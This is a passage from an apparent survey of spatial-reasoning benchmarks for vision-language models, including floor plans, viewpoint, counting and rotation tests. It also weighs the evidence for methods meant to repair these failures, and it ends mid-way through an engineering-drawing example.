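| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 53.6% | 93.1% |
| Humanity's First Exam, one try | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam, 16 tries all right | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 83.4% | – |
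| Spatial-IQ, counting | July 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | – | 82.1% |
| Spatial-IQ, quarter turn, answer is a number | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | – | 46.4% |
| Spatial-IQ, quarter turn, answer is a picture | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% | – | 96.5% |

The models in the Spatial-IQ rows are older than the others, so those rows say little about the newest models.

### Floor plans from photographs

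In Blueprint-Bench 2, a model looks at about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and draws a plan of its rooms and doorways. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and keeps a notepad from one to the next.

A program scores the plan as a network, in which rooms are points and doorways are lines between them. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections that appear in both the drawn plan and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a hall opens onto a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom, but the model's plan puts the bathroom door in the bedroom instead of the hall. The plans share three of five distinct connections, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The rest comes from comparing the number of doors in each room (20%), how densely the rooms connect (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%)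 and orientation (5%). Andon Labs rescales the result so that a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

The scoring ignores quarter turns and mirroring, so a model loses no points for drawing the whole apartment as its mirror image, a mistake that mental rotation tests are largely designed to catch. A good score therefore shows that a model can work out which rooms connect, but not that it can tell the apartment from its reflection.

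The tie with people is also approximate, because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments and a different 12 might have given a different score. People's score of 0.586 is far from perfect, so Gemini 4 Carbon has matched them on a task they find hard. Still, the best score has risen quickly, by about 0.04 a month. GPT-5.5, one of the leaders when Andon Labs released the test in May 2026, scored 0.362.

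Andon Labs reports that the best models use the notepad to record how apartments are usually laid out. This is sensible, but it lets a model gain points by assuming that a bathroom opens onto a hall instead of working it out from the photographs. A run without the photographs would show how many points come from such assumptions.

### What a picture implies

The companies Scale AI and Elorian built Humanity's Sixth Sense, which has 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes an example that shows a striped flag on a pole and asks which way the wind is blowing. The flag is streaming towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on each of three attempts that the wind blew from right to left across the picture. Another example asks whether two more white books would fit on a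 library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but the same three models always answered that there was too little space.

Twenty annotators answered the questions in their own words, as the models did, and got 93.1% right. This score is high partly because Guo and colleagues dropped questions that divide people. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of reviewers kept only those on which they agreed unanimously. This filtering should also have helped the models by removing ambiguous questions, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points.

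The models' low scores don't come from ignoring the images or from harsh grading. When Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers, and two models from other companies agreed with its grading more than 95% of the time.

People scored 94.9% on the questions about space and physical fit, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Some of these questions ask what someone elsewhere in the scene can see. On those, GPT-6 Astra scored 44% at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40%, though both figures are rough because the test has only about 47 questions of each kind. Misjudging which way something faces caused 28% of all the models' failures on these questions, misjudging a line of sight caused 23%, and treating things that overlap in the picture as if they lined up in depth caused 19%. Answering from the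 wrong viewpoint, the main error in older models, caused only 9%.

Tools helped with some of this. Guo and colleagues ran models inside Claude Code and Codex, software that lets a model work in many steps, for example by zooming in on part of a picture. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 59.3%. Across four pairs of model and software, errors about size and fit fell from 137 to 105. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't reveal how far away things are, and errors from reading overlap as depth barely changed, going from 102 to 101.

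GPT-6 Astra reached 85% of the human score on floor plans but only 58% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, so the difference between the tests appears even with the same model. One reason is that people do much worse on floor plans, which makes the human score easier to match. The floor-plan task also probably suits models better, because a model has many photographs of each apartment and can turn them into a list of rooms and doors, and written reasoning tends to help with lists. Many questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense depend on judging depth or size from a single picture, where there is little to list.

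### Getting it right every time

Humanity's First Exam, by researchers at Google, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants change names, the order of clauses or details of the picture, but test the same skill at the same difficulty.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong. They also had four people answer each original question without a calculator or other aids, and dropped it if more than one failed. The human score on the kept questions therefore could not fall below 75%. It was 90.8%, compared with 80.3% on the full set of candidates. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, follows the stricter principle of establishing, independently of model performance, that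 people can solve a question.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, but the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, more than the people did. Nearly all of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the selection reflects earlier models' weaknesses.

To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question from each model. They calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered all four versions four times each. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, although each could solve every family at least once in 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

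Some of the drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. A model that made random mistakes on 2.2% of its answers, GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate, would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because it fails a few questions almost every time and gets the rest right almost every time. Asking it again and taking the most common answer would therefore fix few of its errors.

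It isn't clear that people are more reliable. Each person answered a question only once, and nobody answered the variants. Someone who made random mistakes on 9.2% of tries would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. People would probably catch many of their mistakes by checking, but the study did not measure this.

Spatial questions made up 27 of the 136 families. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right on 90.1% of them, Claude Fable 5.2 on 74.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon on 73.1%. With so few families, these figures are uncertain, and Gemini 4 Carbon's range is 57% to 88%. Still, the model that ties with people on floor plans is not dependable on simple spatial questions.

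Across all the questions, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The largest group, 31%, misjudged a position, direction or path, and 23% miscounted. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by reading the models' answers, and a check with Gemini 4 Carbon put the share of visual errors at 72%. However, two models can make the same mistakes, and sorting errors by reading answers is as weak a method here as it was for rotation.

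The effect of extra reasoning is better evidence that the problem is visual. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised its all-right score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Visual questions were also the type people did best on and models did worst on.

### Right totals, wrong steps

Spatial-IQ, by researchers at NVIDIA and Yale, breaks the task of counting stacked objects into the steps it seems to require. The solver sees a picture of identical boxes or cans stacked on a 4 × 4 × 4 grid and has to give the total number, including any hidden ones that must be there to hold up the others. A program generated about 80,000 of these scenes, and the main test uses 3,000 pictures of them.

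Nine smaller questions test the steps. One is about the type of object, and four are about the number of separate clusters, columns, layers and visible objects. The other four are about the number of objects in the top layer, visible objects directly beneath the top layer, visible objects supporting it further down, and visible objects resting on a hidden one.

People gave the right total 82.1% of the time, while the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, did so 17.7% of the time. The people were NVIDIA annotators who answered 100 questions of the same type in a row after three practice questions with answers, while the models got no practice. This probably widened the gap somewhat, but not enough to explain a 64-point difference.

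Correct answers to the larger questions often came with wrong answers to the smaller ones. When people counted the visible objects correctly, they had also got the number of columns or layers right 84.5% of the time, averaged over the two, compared with 56.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Rim and colleagues also checked whether the errors in the smaller answers added up to the error in the total. For example, a solver who counts one visible object too many and makes no other mistake should give a total that is one too high. People's errors matched in this way in 69.1% of scenes, Qwen3.5-27B's in 64.2% and Gemini 3 Pro's in 18.6%. The two models were about equally accurate on the total, so comparing that accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

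A correct total after a wrong step isn't necessarily luck. Someone looking at a nearly solid block can multiply its sides and subtract the gaps, without counting the visible objects. Both people and models did better on dense stacks, where this method works best. Rim and colleagues therefore treat their steps as a diagnosis, not as a requirement.

Their training experiment produced the clearest case of a model getting totals right without the steps. Training on totals alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 2.9% to 40.1%, but the model never answered four of the smaller questions correctly, and in 88% of cases it repeated the total when asked one of them. This is partly because it had learned to give only totals. Another copy of the model learned to write out the steps before the total, then was trained further with rewards for correct totals. It reached 62.6%, and its errors added up in 93.3% of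 scenes. The test stacks were not in the training data, but they came from the same generator.

#### Two views of a stack

In Spatial-IQ's mental rotation task, the solver sees two views of the same stack, a quarter or half turn apart, and counts the objects visible only in the second. Because the solver sees both views, the task tests matching them more than imagining a turn.

On the quarter turn, the gap between people and the best model depended on the test format. In one format, people scored 46.4% and the models scored between 3.5% (GLM-4.6V-Flash) and 40.1% (Claude Opus 4.6), so the best model was 6 points behind. Rim and colleagues also ran a version with five pictures to choose from, each with different objects coloured in, where chance was 20%. People scored 96.5% on that version and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41.7%, a gap of 55 points.

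Both figures are imperfect measures. When the answer is a number, one miscounted object makes it wrong, so the scores may understate how well people understood the views. Guessing also seems to raise scores. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted the visible objects correctly in only 0.2% of scenes but scored 25.7% on the quarter turn, probably by naming a small number that is often right. In the picture version, the models were told that the options coloured the second view, when they actually coloured the first. Rim and colleagues acknowledge this error, which may have lowered the models' scores.

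### Does rewording still change the answer?

*Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, was an early demonstration that wording matters. It introduced TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects side by side on a table. The researchers asked three small open models about left and right in eight ways. The last column of the table gives Llama 3.2's score when given a written description of the scene instead of the picture.

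| Form of the question | Idefics2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true or false? | 95% | 86% | 99% |
| Which of four statements is correct? | 84% | 86% | 93% |
| Which of four statements does not hold? | 43% | 44% | 85% |
| Is A to the left or to the right of B? | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| Fill in both objects: "__ is to the left of __" | 39% | 26% | 96% |

Two of the four statements were always correct, so random guessing would score 50% on the questions that offered them. Both models scored below 50% when asked for a false statement. Llama 3.2's text scores show that it could interpret the questions, but its skill with one form did not carry over to the others. Its answers also followed patterns unrelated to the picture. When asked for a correct statement, 85% of the time it chose one that named the right-hand object first.

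The best recent models mostly no longer have this problem, at least on simple questions. GPT-5 already gave consistent answers to nearly all of SpinBench's paired questions. In Humanity's First Exam, the 12 best models' scores on the original questions and the variants differed by at most 4.5 points.

These averages hide failures on individual versions. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family, it usually failed only one of the four versions. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three. The versions can differ in their pictures as well as their wording, so some may be harder to see. Even so, a correct answer to one version is weak evidence that a model will get the others right.

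Answer format also still affects the scores of both people and models. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,400 questions about real photographs with and without answer options. Without options, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 54.29% to 40.93%, and people's fell from 87.57% to 64.93%. The gap narrowed from 33 points to 24 with no change in the spatial reasoning ability of either.

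### What a high score proves

A high score shows that a model can answer that kind of question, in that format, at about that rate. The model may have reached its answers without spatial reasoning, and each of four controls rules out a different way it could have done so.

Removing the images tests whether the model needs them. Humanity's Sixth Sense passes this check, but a model answered BedBench's flawed multiple-choice question perfectly without the images. The check is easy to run, though it rules out only guessing from the words and options.

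Rewording a question or redrawing its picture shows whether a correct answer depended on the particular wording or image. This test works best when a question counts as solved only if the model gets every version right, since averages hide the failures. Researchers also have to state the number of tries, because the same model can score 100% on Humanity's First Exam if it needs one correct answer in several tries, 96% if it gets a single try, and 80% if every try must be correct.

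Linked questions are the most informative control for spatial reasoning because they test whether a model's answers could all describe the same scene. Contradictory answers, such as views that no single room could produce, are stronger evidence of failure than a skipped step, because another valid method might not need that step.

A model can't answer newly written questions from memory. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and keep 432 of the 544 private. Guo and colleagues also wrote new questions, but took the pictures from the public web, so models may have seen some of them in training. For a model trained on generated pictures, new questions from the same generator are weaker evidence of spatial skill than questions with pictures from a different source. Rim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on computer-generated stacks of boxes. It then counted the boxes correctly in 38.0%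 of 50 photographed stacks, up from 4.0% before training, and in 50.7% of generated stacks. Much of what it learned carried over to photographs, though 50 are too few to measure the loss precisely.

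## Can the failures be repaired?

Researchers have tried to repair these failures by having a model write out its reasoning, training it on more examples, adding special symbols for direction to its vocabulary, and showing it the missing view. Each method raises some scores, but the gains are much smaller, and sometimes vanish, on questions unlike those the model was trained on.

### Written reasoning

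*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks, with and without a prompt to think first. The prompt lowered accuracy by 3% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average fell from 62.68% to 59.68%. The largest drop was on CV-Bench's questions about depth and distance (83.78% to 76.09%), while the score on another 3D test, 3DSRBench, rose slightly.

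Training a model to reason did not help much either. Eight of the 17 models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other teams had trained further to think step by step. Of these, only Vision-G1, at 63.26%, beat the original model answering directly. ViGoRL and TreeVGR, which were trained specifically for spatial tasks, scored 60.68% and 61.11%.

Kancheti and colleagues also replaced every picture with a plain grey one and added the option "cannot determine", which was then always the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time when answering directly and 43.4% when reasoning first. The eight reasoning models chose it between 5.55% and 47.73% of the time. Asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL gave coordinates for a cave entrance in the grey picture and concluded that it lay below the trees. The test shows that models can invent details in their written reasoning,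 but not how often they do so with real pictures, because a model may have learned always to pick a definite answer.

For five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, reasoning raised or lowered the average by at most 1.23 points. Their reasoning is also shorter. GPT-5-mini's is about 350 characters long, compared with 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Kancheti and colleagues suspect that this brevity protects them, but did not test the idea by shortening the open models' reasoning.

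#### How a written sentence replaces the picture

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested where written reasoning goes wrong, using two-option questions about which object is in front or on the left. When neutral filler text of the same length replaced the reasoning, in a separate turn, open models scored within 2.3 points of their direct answers. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered less than a point. The loss must therefore come from the content of the reasoning rather than its length or fading access to the image.

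To test whether models still use the picture after writing their reasoning, Zhang made pairs of images that differ only in which of two shapes lies on top. Zhang kept a model's own reasoning, removed its conclusion, and swapped the image for its twin. A score of 0 means the swap has no effect on the answer, and 100 means the answer always changes to match the new image. Seven small open models scored between 3.0 and 76.5 when answering directly, but only 2.0 to 8.9 with their own reasoning in place. On photographs that Zhang mirrored to reverse left and right, the average score fell from 69.6 to 3.4. The models had written 125 false relations about these photographs and never used the picture to correct one.

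Writing a relation should therefore help when that relation is more accurate than the model's direct answer, and hurt when it is less accurate. The table gives some of Zhang's results. The middle column covers only questions for which the model wrote a relation.

| Model and test | Direct answer | Written relation | Answer after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, front shape always larger | 82.1% | 61.5% | 61.9% |
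| Qwen3-VL-32B, size and height uninformative | 96.3% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3-8B, size and height uninformative | 63.7% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D, size and height uninformative | 88.2% | 93.0% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard overlaps | 85.2% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard overlaps | 91.3% | 93.2% | 93.2% |

InternVL3-8B improved because its direct answers relied on the rule that the lower shape is nearer, which is useless in this test, and writing sentences before answering made it rely on that rule less. Molmo-7B-D did worse because it often failed to turn its sentences into an answer, although they were usually right. When Zhang inserted the true statement that F is in front of K, Molmo-7B-D correctly answered 99.0% of questions that used the same wording, but only 17.1% of those that asked whether K is behind F.

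Of the questions that the seven small models got wrong because of writing, 57% had a false written relation and 24% had a true relation followed by the wrong answer. When a model wrote something false, a probe on its middle layers could still recover the true order with 88% to 93% balanced accuracy in the three models tested. This fits the evidence that spatial information can be present in a model without reaching its answer.

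When their own text was held fixed and the image was swapped, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon still followed the new image, scoring between 74 and 92 on the hard overlaps. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 scored below 5. Zhang had switched off hidden reasoning for these three, so the difference may come from reasoning at the moment of answering rather than the models themselves. Looking again let Claude Opus 5.5 notice that the picture had changed, but not correct the false relations it had written about the original. In a pilot with one open model, fine-tuning on fixed reasoning texts, in which the picture determined the right answer, restored the model's use of photographs.

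#### Why a turn is hard to put into words

Zhang's questions concern relations that are visible in the picture and take one sentence to state. A rotation takes several sentences to describe, and ordinary words are too coarse for most of them. For example, when the four-cube figure whose steps run right, back and up turns anticlockwise by an angle θ about the vertical axis, the first step points along (cos θ, sin θ, 0), the second along (−sin θ, cos θ, 0), and the third still points up. At 20°, the steps run right and back, then left and back, then up. The same words describe the figure at 70°, though the pictures look quite different, so a description needs numbers to distinguish the two.

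Words can distinguish a turned figure from its mirror image, but the two descriptions may differ only in the order of their phrases. A turn of between 90° and 180° gives the steps "left and back, left and forward, up", where forward means towards the viewer. The mirror image, turned by less than 90°, gives "left and forward, left and back, up". If a model wrote each of the three directions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all three right only 73% of the time, and Zhang's results suggest that many models would not check the picture again.

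Written reasoning suits problems whose steps can be stated exactly in words. For example, a quarter turn changes "right" to "back", a view from behind swaps left and right, and a list of colours can be written out one item at a time. A model can also calculate with written coordinates, which works for any angle, but it first has to read the coordinates from the picture.

### Practice at judging viewpoints

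Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Actial*, reasoned that a model has to recognise how the camera moved between two pictures before it can combine them. They generated 100,000 questions from MVImgNet, a set of photographs of real objects taken from many sides, with recorded camera positions. Each question shows one object from two directions between 20° and 100° apart. It asks whether the camera moved left or right from its own viewpoint, whether it moved left or right from the object's viewpoint, or which way it turned. The third answer option, no movement, is a distractor.

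Actial starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and is trained in two stages. The first stage is supervised training on questions paired with their correct answers, which makes the model more likely to produce those answers. About one example in ten also includes worked reasoning, so that the model continues to explain its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated this reasoning after being given the correct answers.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on SAT, a broader set of computer-generated spatial questions. It rewards correct answers without prescribing the reasoning. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training shifts the model towards the answers with positive scores.

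On 1,000 held-out viewpoint questions, the original model scored 12.9%. Random guessing among three options would score 33%, so the model was consistently using a wrong method, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to two-dimensional cues in the images. The first training stage raised the score to 92.2%. The second lowered it to 81.4% because training on other questions undid some of the improvement. Three people averaged 97.67% on 100 of the questions.

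Zhan and colleagues also trained versions of the model with only one of the two stages, which shows what the viewpoint questions contributed elsewhere.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Viewpoint questions only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, camera movement | 53.3% | 99.2% | 55.6% | 99.2% |
| BLINK, relative depth | 78.2% | 79.0% | 83.8% | 79.0% |
| BLINK, spatial relations | 88.8% | 81.8% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
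| CV-Bench, average | 71.2% | 73.1% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| 3DSRBench, average | 45.8% | 46.6% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| 3DSRBench, orientation | 39.3% | 27.9% | 39.4% | 35.5% |

After training on the viewpoint questions, the model nearly solved BLINK's camera-movement task, which closely resembles them. The training added almost nothing on CV-Bench or 3DSRBench, where reinforcement learning alone did about as well as both stages together. It made the model worse on questions about which way an object faces, where practice with viewpoints ought to help. Zhan and colleagues present the results as evidence that viewpoint training activates a general spatial ability, but this comparison suggests that it taught a narrow skill and that the broader gain came separately from SAT. On MMSI-Bench, a harder test with several images per question, the full model's score rose only from 26.5% to 28.9%.

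### Practice at describing three views

In *3ViewSense*, Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026) borrowed the front, left and top views of engineering drawings. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to write a structured description of those three views from one picture of a scene. They then trained it to reason from the descriptions to an answer, using examples written by Gemini 3 Flash and keeping only those that reached the correct answer. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning in two versions, one that gives credit only for the exact count and one that gives partial credit, taking 0.2 off the reward for each block by which the count is wrong.

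Three views do not always determine how many blocks a stack contains. Suppose four columns stand in a 2 × 2 square, and the front and left views both show a height of two everywhere. The stack has eight blocks if every column is two high, but it could have seven, or six if the tall columns stand at opposite corners. Zhan and colleagues removed such stacks from the training data by checking each column against the others in its row and line. This makes the data consistent, but the model was trained only on stacks that three views fully determine.

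The results below are for the version with partial credit. The unfamiliar scenes come from a block-building game engine, where the blocks lie in irregular heaps, and from an image generator.

| Task | Qwen3-VL-4B | 3ViewSense |
|---|---|---|
| Block counting, familiar scenes | 6.2% | 94.4% |
| Block counting, unfamiliar scenes | 21.2% | 38.7% |
| Object position, unfamiliar scenes | 46.7% | 76.1% |
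| Object counting, unfamiliar scenes | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| MindCube-Tiny | 27.2% | 38.9% |
| SPBench, single images | 22.2% | 25.4% |
| ViewSpatial, camera's perspective | 35.5% | 37.1% |

The gain on object position is large and carries over to pictures from a different source, unlike most of the gain on block counting. The apparent success on MindCube-Tiny is a move from below chance to a little above it, since guessing on the full MindCube scores between 31% and 36%. The much older Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 36.1% without this training.

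To test whether the three views mattered, Zhan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the answers alone. On their own benchmark, it scored higher than the copy trained to reason from views, with 80.3% against 70.3% on familiar scenes and 49.8% against 46.6% on unfamiliar ones. On SPBench and ViewSpatial, it scored only 1.3% and 7.2%, while the view-based copy scored 21.2% and 34.1%. They conclude that view-based reasoning makes the skill transferable. But the original model scored 22.2% and 35.5% on those two tests, so at this stage of training the view-based copy had not improved on either and had only avoided a large drop. The answer-only copy seems to have lost the ability to answer in any other format.

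A simpler experiment better supports the idea that the views are useful. When Zhan and colleagues added a written description of the front, left and top views to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by more than 30 points with no training. Adding a few worked examples of the method slightly improved the strongest closed models and made most open models worse. So a correct description helps, but most models cannot produce one on request.

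Spatial-IQ's training likewise carried over to photographs only in part, and BedBench's researchers tested theirs only on objects from the same generator.

### Special tokens for direction

*Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* adds tokens to LLaVA-1.5-13B's vocabulary to represent facts that determine whose left and right a question refers to.

Embodiment tokens record the positions of a person's shoulders and hips in the image, followed by one of eight body directions. If the right shoulder appears to the right of the left shoulder, the person is facing away from the camera and shares its left and right. Otherwise, the person is facing the camera, and left and right are swapped. Rotation tokens record the position and facing direction of the reference and queried objects, so they also work for dogs and chairs. Their directions are in steps of 36°. The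 model first learned to produce the tokens from about 20,000 photographs, then learned to reason with them from a few hundred examples.

As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same information written in ordinary words. The scores below are averages over prompts for a direct answer and prompts for written reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary words | Rotation tokens |
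|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated figures at set angles | 50% | 88% | 90% |
| Isle Bricks V2 (toy figures) | 52% | 87% | 87% |
| Photographs of one person | 29% | 84% | 86% |
| 3DSRBench, orientation questions | 40% | 62% | 62% |

Training made a large difference, but ordinary words worked as well as rotation tokens, or nearly as well. These results don't support the researchers' argument that a model needs separate tokens for spatial information to take another viewpoint reliably. Embodiment tokens had a clearer advantage on the computer-generated figures, scoring 95% to 98% against 83% for words, but did worse than words on 3DSRBench, where many of the reference objects have no shoulders. Three of the four tests contain only 40 to 45 questions, so small differences mean little.

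Part of the gain may come from replacing the old habit with a new one, in which the model swaps left and right more often without always checking the direction. Rotation tokens raised accuracy from 14% to 91% on photographs in which the person and the camera had opposite viewpoints, but lowered it from 80% to 65% when they shared a viewpoint. Embodiment tokens caused a similar fall, from 83% to 58%.

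### Generating the missing view

In *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, a model that can both read and generate images, to draw an unseen view before answering a spatial question. Given a picture and a question, the model generates the view by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It then reads that image alongside the original picture and answers. During training, a simulator supplies the true view, and the model learns both to match it and to give the right answer.

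They built three tasks. In perspective taking, the model sees a room and says whether an object would be on the left or right, or nearer or farther, if the viewer moved to a marked spot. In path tracing, it sees a top-down map and says what a walker would see to one side at the midpoint of a route. In counting, it counts the objects that appear in several overlapping pictures, and the image it generates is a top-down map. The last two columns of the table show tests outside the training data, in another simulator and in real buildings.

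| Training | Perspective taking | Path tracing | Counting | Perspective taking, new simulator | Path tracing, real buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 29.9% | 35.4% | 62.7% | 42.7% |
| Answers only | 97.5% | 65.7% | 63.9% | 82.0% | 54.7% |
| Written reasoning | 83.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% | 70.3% | 52.2% |
| Missing view | 96.8% | 49.0% | 67.3% | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Mix of missing view and answers only | 97.8% | 66.7% | 62.3% | 87.7% | 58.6% |
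| GPT-5, without this training | 79.8% | 60.2% | 53.5% | 69.3% | 80.9% |

Training on answers alone accounts for most of the improvement. Training with the missing view adds about 5 points in the new simulator and 3.4 points in counting, which is nine of the 260 questions. These margins are somewhat inflated, because each trained model's score is the better of its results with and without generating its intermediate step. In real buildings, every version remained more than 20 points behind GPT-5, so much of what the model learned about path tracing did not transfer from the simulator. Training on written reasoning did worse than training on answers alone everywhere, even though GPT-5.1 had written the training examples from the simulator's exact data.

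On one version of path tracing, the model trained with missing views scored 61.1% when it answered directly, 50.4% when it first generated its view, and 86.7% when it was given the true view. The model could use a correct view well, but the views it generated were bad enough to lower its accuracy. For perspective taking, where the generated views were already good, the true view made no difference.

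Transfer to outside benchmarks was modest. On 66 perspective-taking questions from SAT, the score rose from 34.9% to 59.1% after training on answers alone and to 63.6% after mixed training. On 200 counting questions about cluttered tables, mixed training raised the score from 29.0% to 37.0%, while training with the missing view alone left it at 28.5%. Bigverdi and colleagues also found that answer-only training on the counting task raised scores by 8 to 11.5 points on three benchmarks with different kinds of question, including MindCube. This was the broadest transfer among these training methods, and the training used no generated views.

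### A tool that turns the object

A graphics program can produce the missing view exactly, which eliminates generation errors. But when Hayashi and Hirata gave GPT-5.2 a rotation tool, it did little better than the 50% it scored without one, unless a reset command put matching objects into the same view.

The experiments first ruled out some easy explanations. The model had to take at least five turns with the tool, because otherwise it answered at once without looking. Prompting it to match pictures directly, estimate the angle first or classify each option as it went made no meaningful difference. Even when it requested a full circle of views and only had to find a matching one, it scored 52.5%. A later model, GPT-5.4, scored 45% to 52%, though with a prompt written for GPT-5.2.

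Hayashi and Hirata then used simpler tests to locate the difficulty. They showed GPT-5.2 an object before and after a 15° turn and asked for the direction. It identified one of six directions correctly, but it answered "right" in four of the six cases, so even the correct answer may have been a default. When the object turned down, the model answered "up" because the top was visible. Six trials are very few, but the model also did poorly in a larger test, where it had up to 12 attempts to turn one object until it matched another. It succeeded for 14 of 80 pairs (17.5%). VGGT, a specialised network trained to recover camera positions from pictures, found the correct rotation for 41 of the same 80 pairs (51.25%) in one step.

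The model was right about half the time on the full task but aligned fewer than a fifth of the pairs, so it must have reached many answers another way, probably from its verbal descriptions of the shapes. Its failure to align most pairs implies that producing the turned picture is only part of mental rotation. A solver also has to judge from the current view which way to turn the shape and how far, and to recognise when the views match. The tool leaves these judgements, which rotation tests measure, to the model.

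VGGT's result is also evidence against blaming the basic network design, because VGGT is a transformer, the type of network that VLMs use. It learned to estimate rotations because its training included exact camera positions. Its errors reflect its training too. It handled every sideways turn in a controlled test but failed when objects tipped far forwards or rolled onto their sides, which photographs rarely show.

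### The missing view, the relation or practice

The table groups the repairs by what they give the model. The percentages compare scores before and after each repair, except those for path tracing, which compare the same trained model with and without an added view.

| What the model gets | Repair | On the test it targets | On other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Actial | 12.9% → 81.4% | 26.5% → 28.9% (MMSI-Bench) |
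| Practice | 3ViewSense | 6.2% → 94.4% | 35.5% → 37.1% (ViewSpatial) |
| Practice at writing the relation | Rotation tokens | 50% → 90% | 40% → 62% (3DSRBench) |
| The true relation | Camera positions, GPT-6 Astra Pro | 40% → 61% | – |
| The missing view, from the model | Path tracing | 61.1% → 50.4% | – |
| The true missing view | Path tracing | 61.1% → 86.7% | – |
| Views on request | Rotation tool, GPT-5.2 | 50.0% → 50–62.5% | – |

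Practice produces the largest gains, but they transfer the least. This is consistent with a model learning a rule that fits the training questions, such as when to swap left and right, rather than a general way to work out views. Practice with rotation tokens transferred better than the other forms, perhaps because it teaches a short rule that 3DSRBench's orientation questions also require.

Giving a VLM the true relation or the true view when it is asked a question helps without further training, but the geometry then has to come from another source. That source was a simulator in path tracing, the exact camera positions for the room questions in *Same Space or Not*, and a separate network and a drawing program in PureSpace. Such systems answer correctly because the VLM no longer does the spatial reasoning. They are useful wherever an exact 3D model already exists, but they don't improve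 the VLM's own spatial ability.

Without an exact model, the weak step is estimating the relation between two views. A network like VGGT could estimate the rotation, a program could apply it, and the VLM could then compare the aligned pictures, a task GPT-5.2 did well after a reset. None of these studies tested this combination on the rotation task, and VGGT's score of 51.25% suggests that about half of the pairs would still be misaligned when the VLM compared them.

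## Can models read engineering drawings and CAD models?

Reading an engineering drawing requires mentally rotating an object, reading numbers and symbols, and knowing enough about manufacturing to recognise what a group of lines represents. SpatialViz-Bench's three-view task leaves out the last two demands, yet o1 picked the correct left view of a solid only 49% of the time.

### A stepped bracket in three views

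Suppose a bracket has a base 60 mm wide, 40 mm deep and 20 mm high. A block 20 mm wide sits on the left end of the base, bringing the height there to 50 mm. A hole 10 mm in diameter runs vertically through the low part. Its centre is at *x* = 40, *y* = 20, where *x* is measured from the left edge, *y* from the front edge and *z* from the bottom.

| | Front view | Top view | Right view |
|---|---|---|---|
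| Outline | An L, 60 mm wide and 50 mm high | A rectangle, 60 × 40 mm | A rectangle, 40 × 50 mm |
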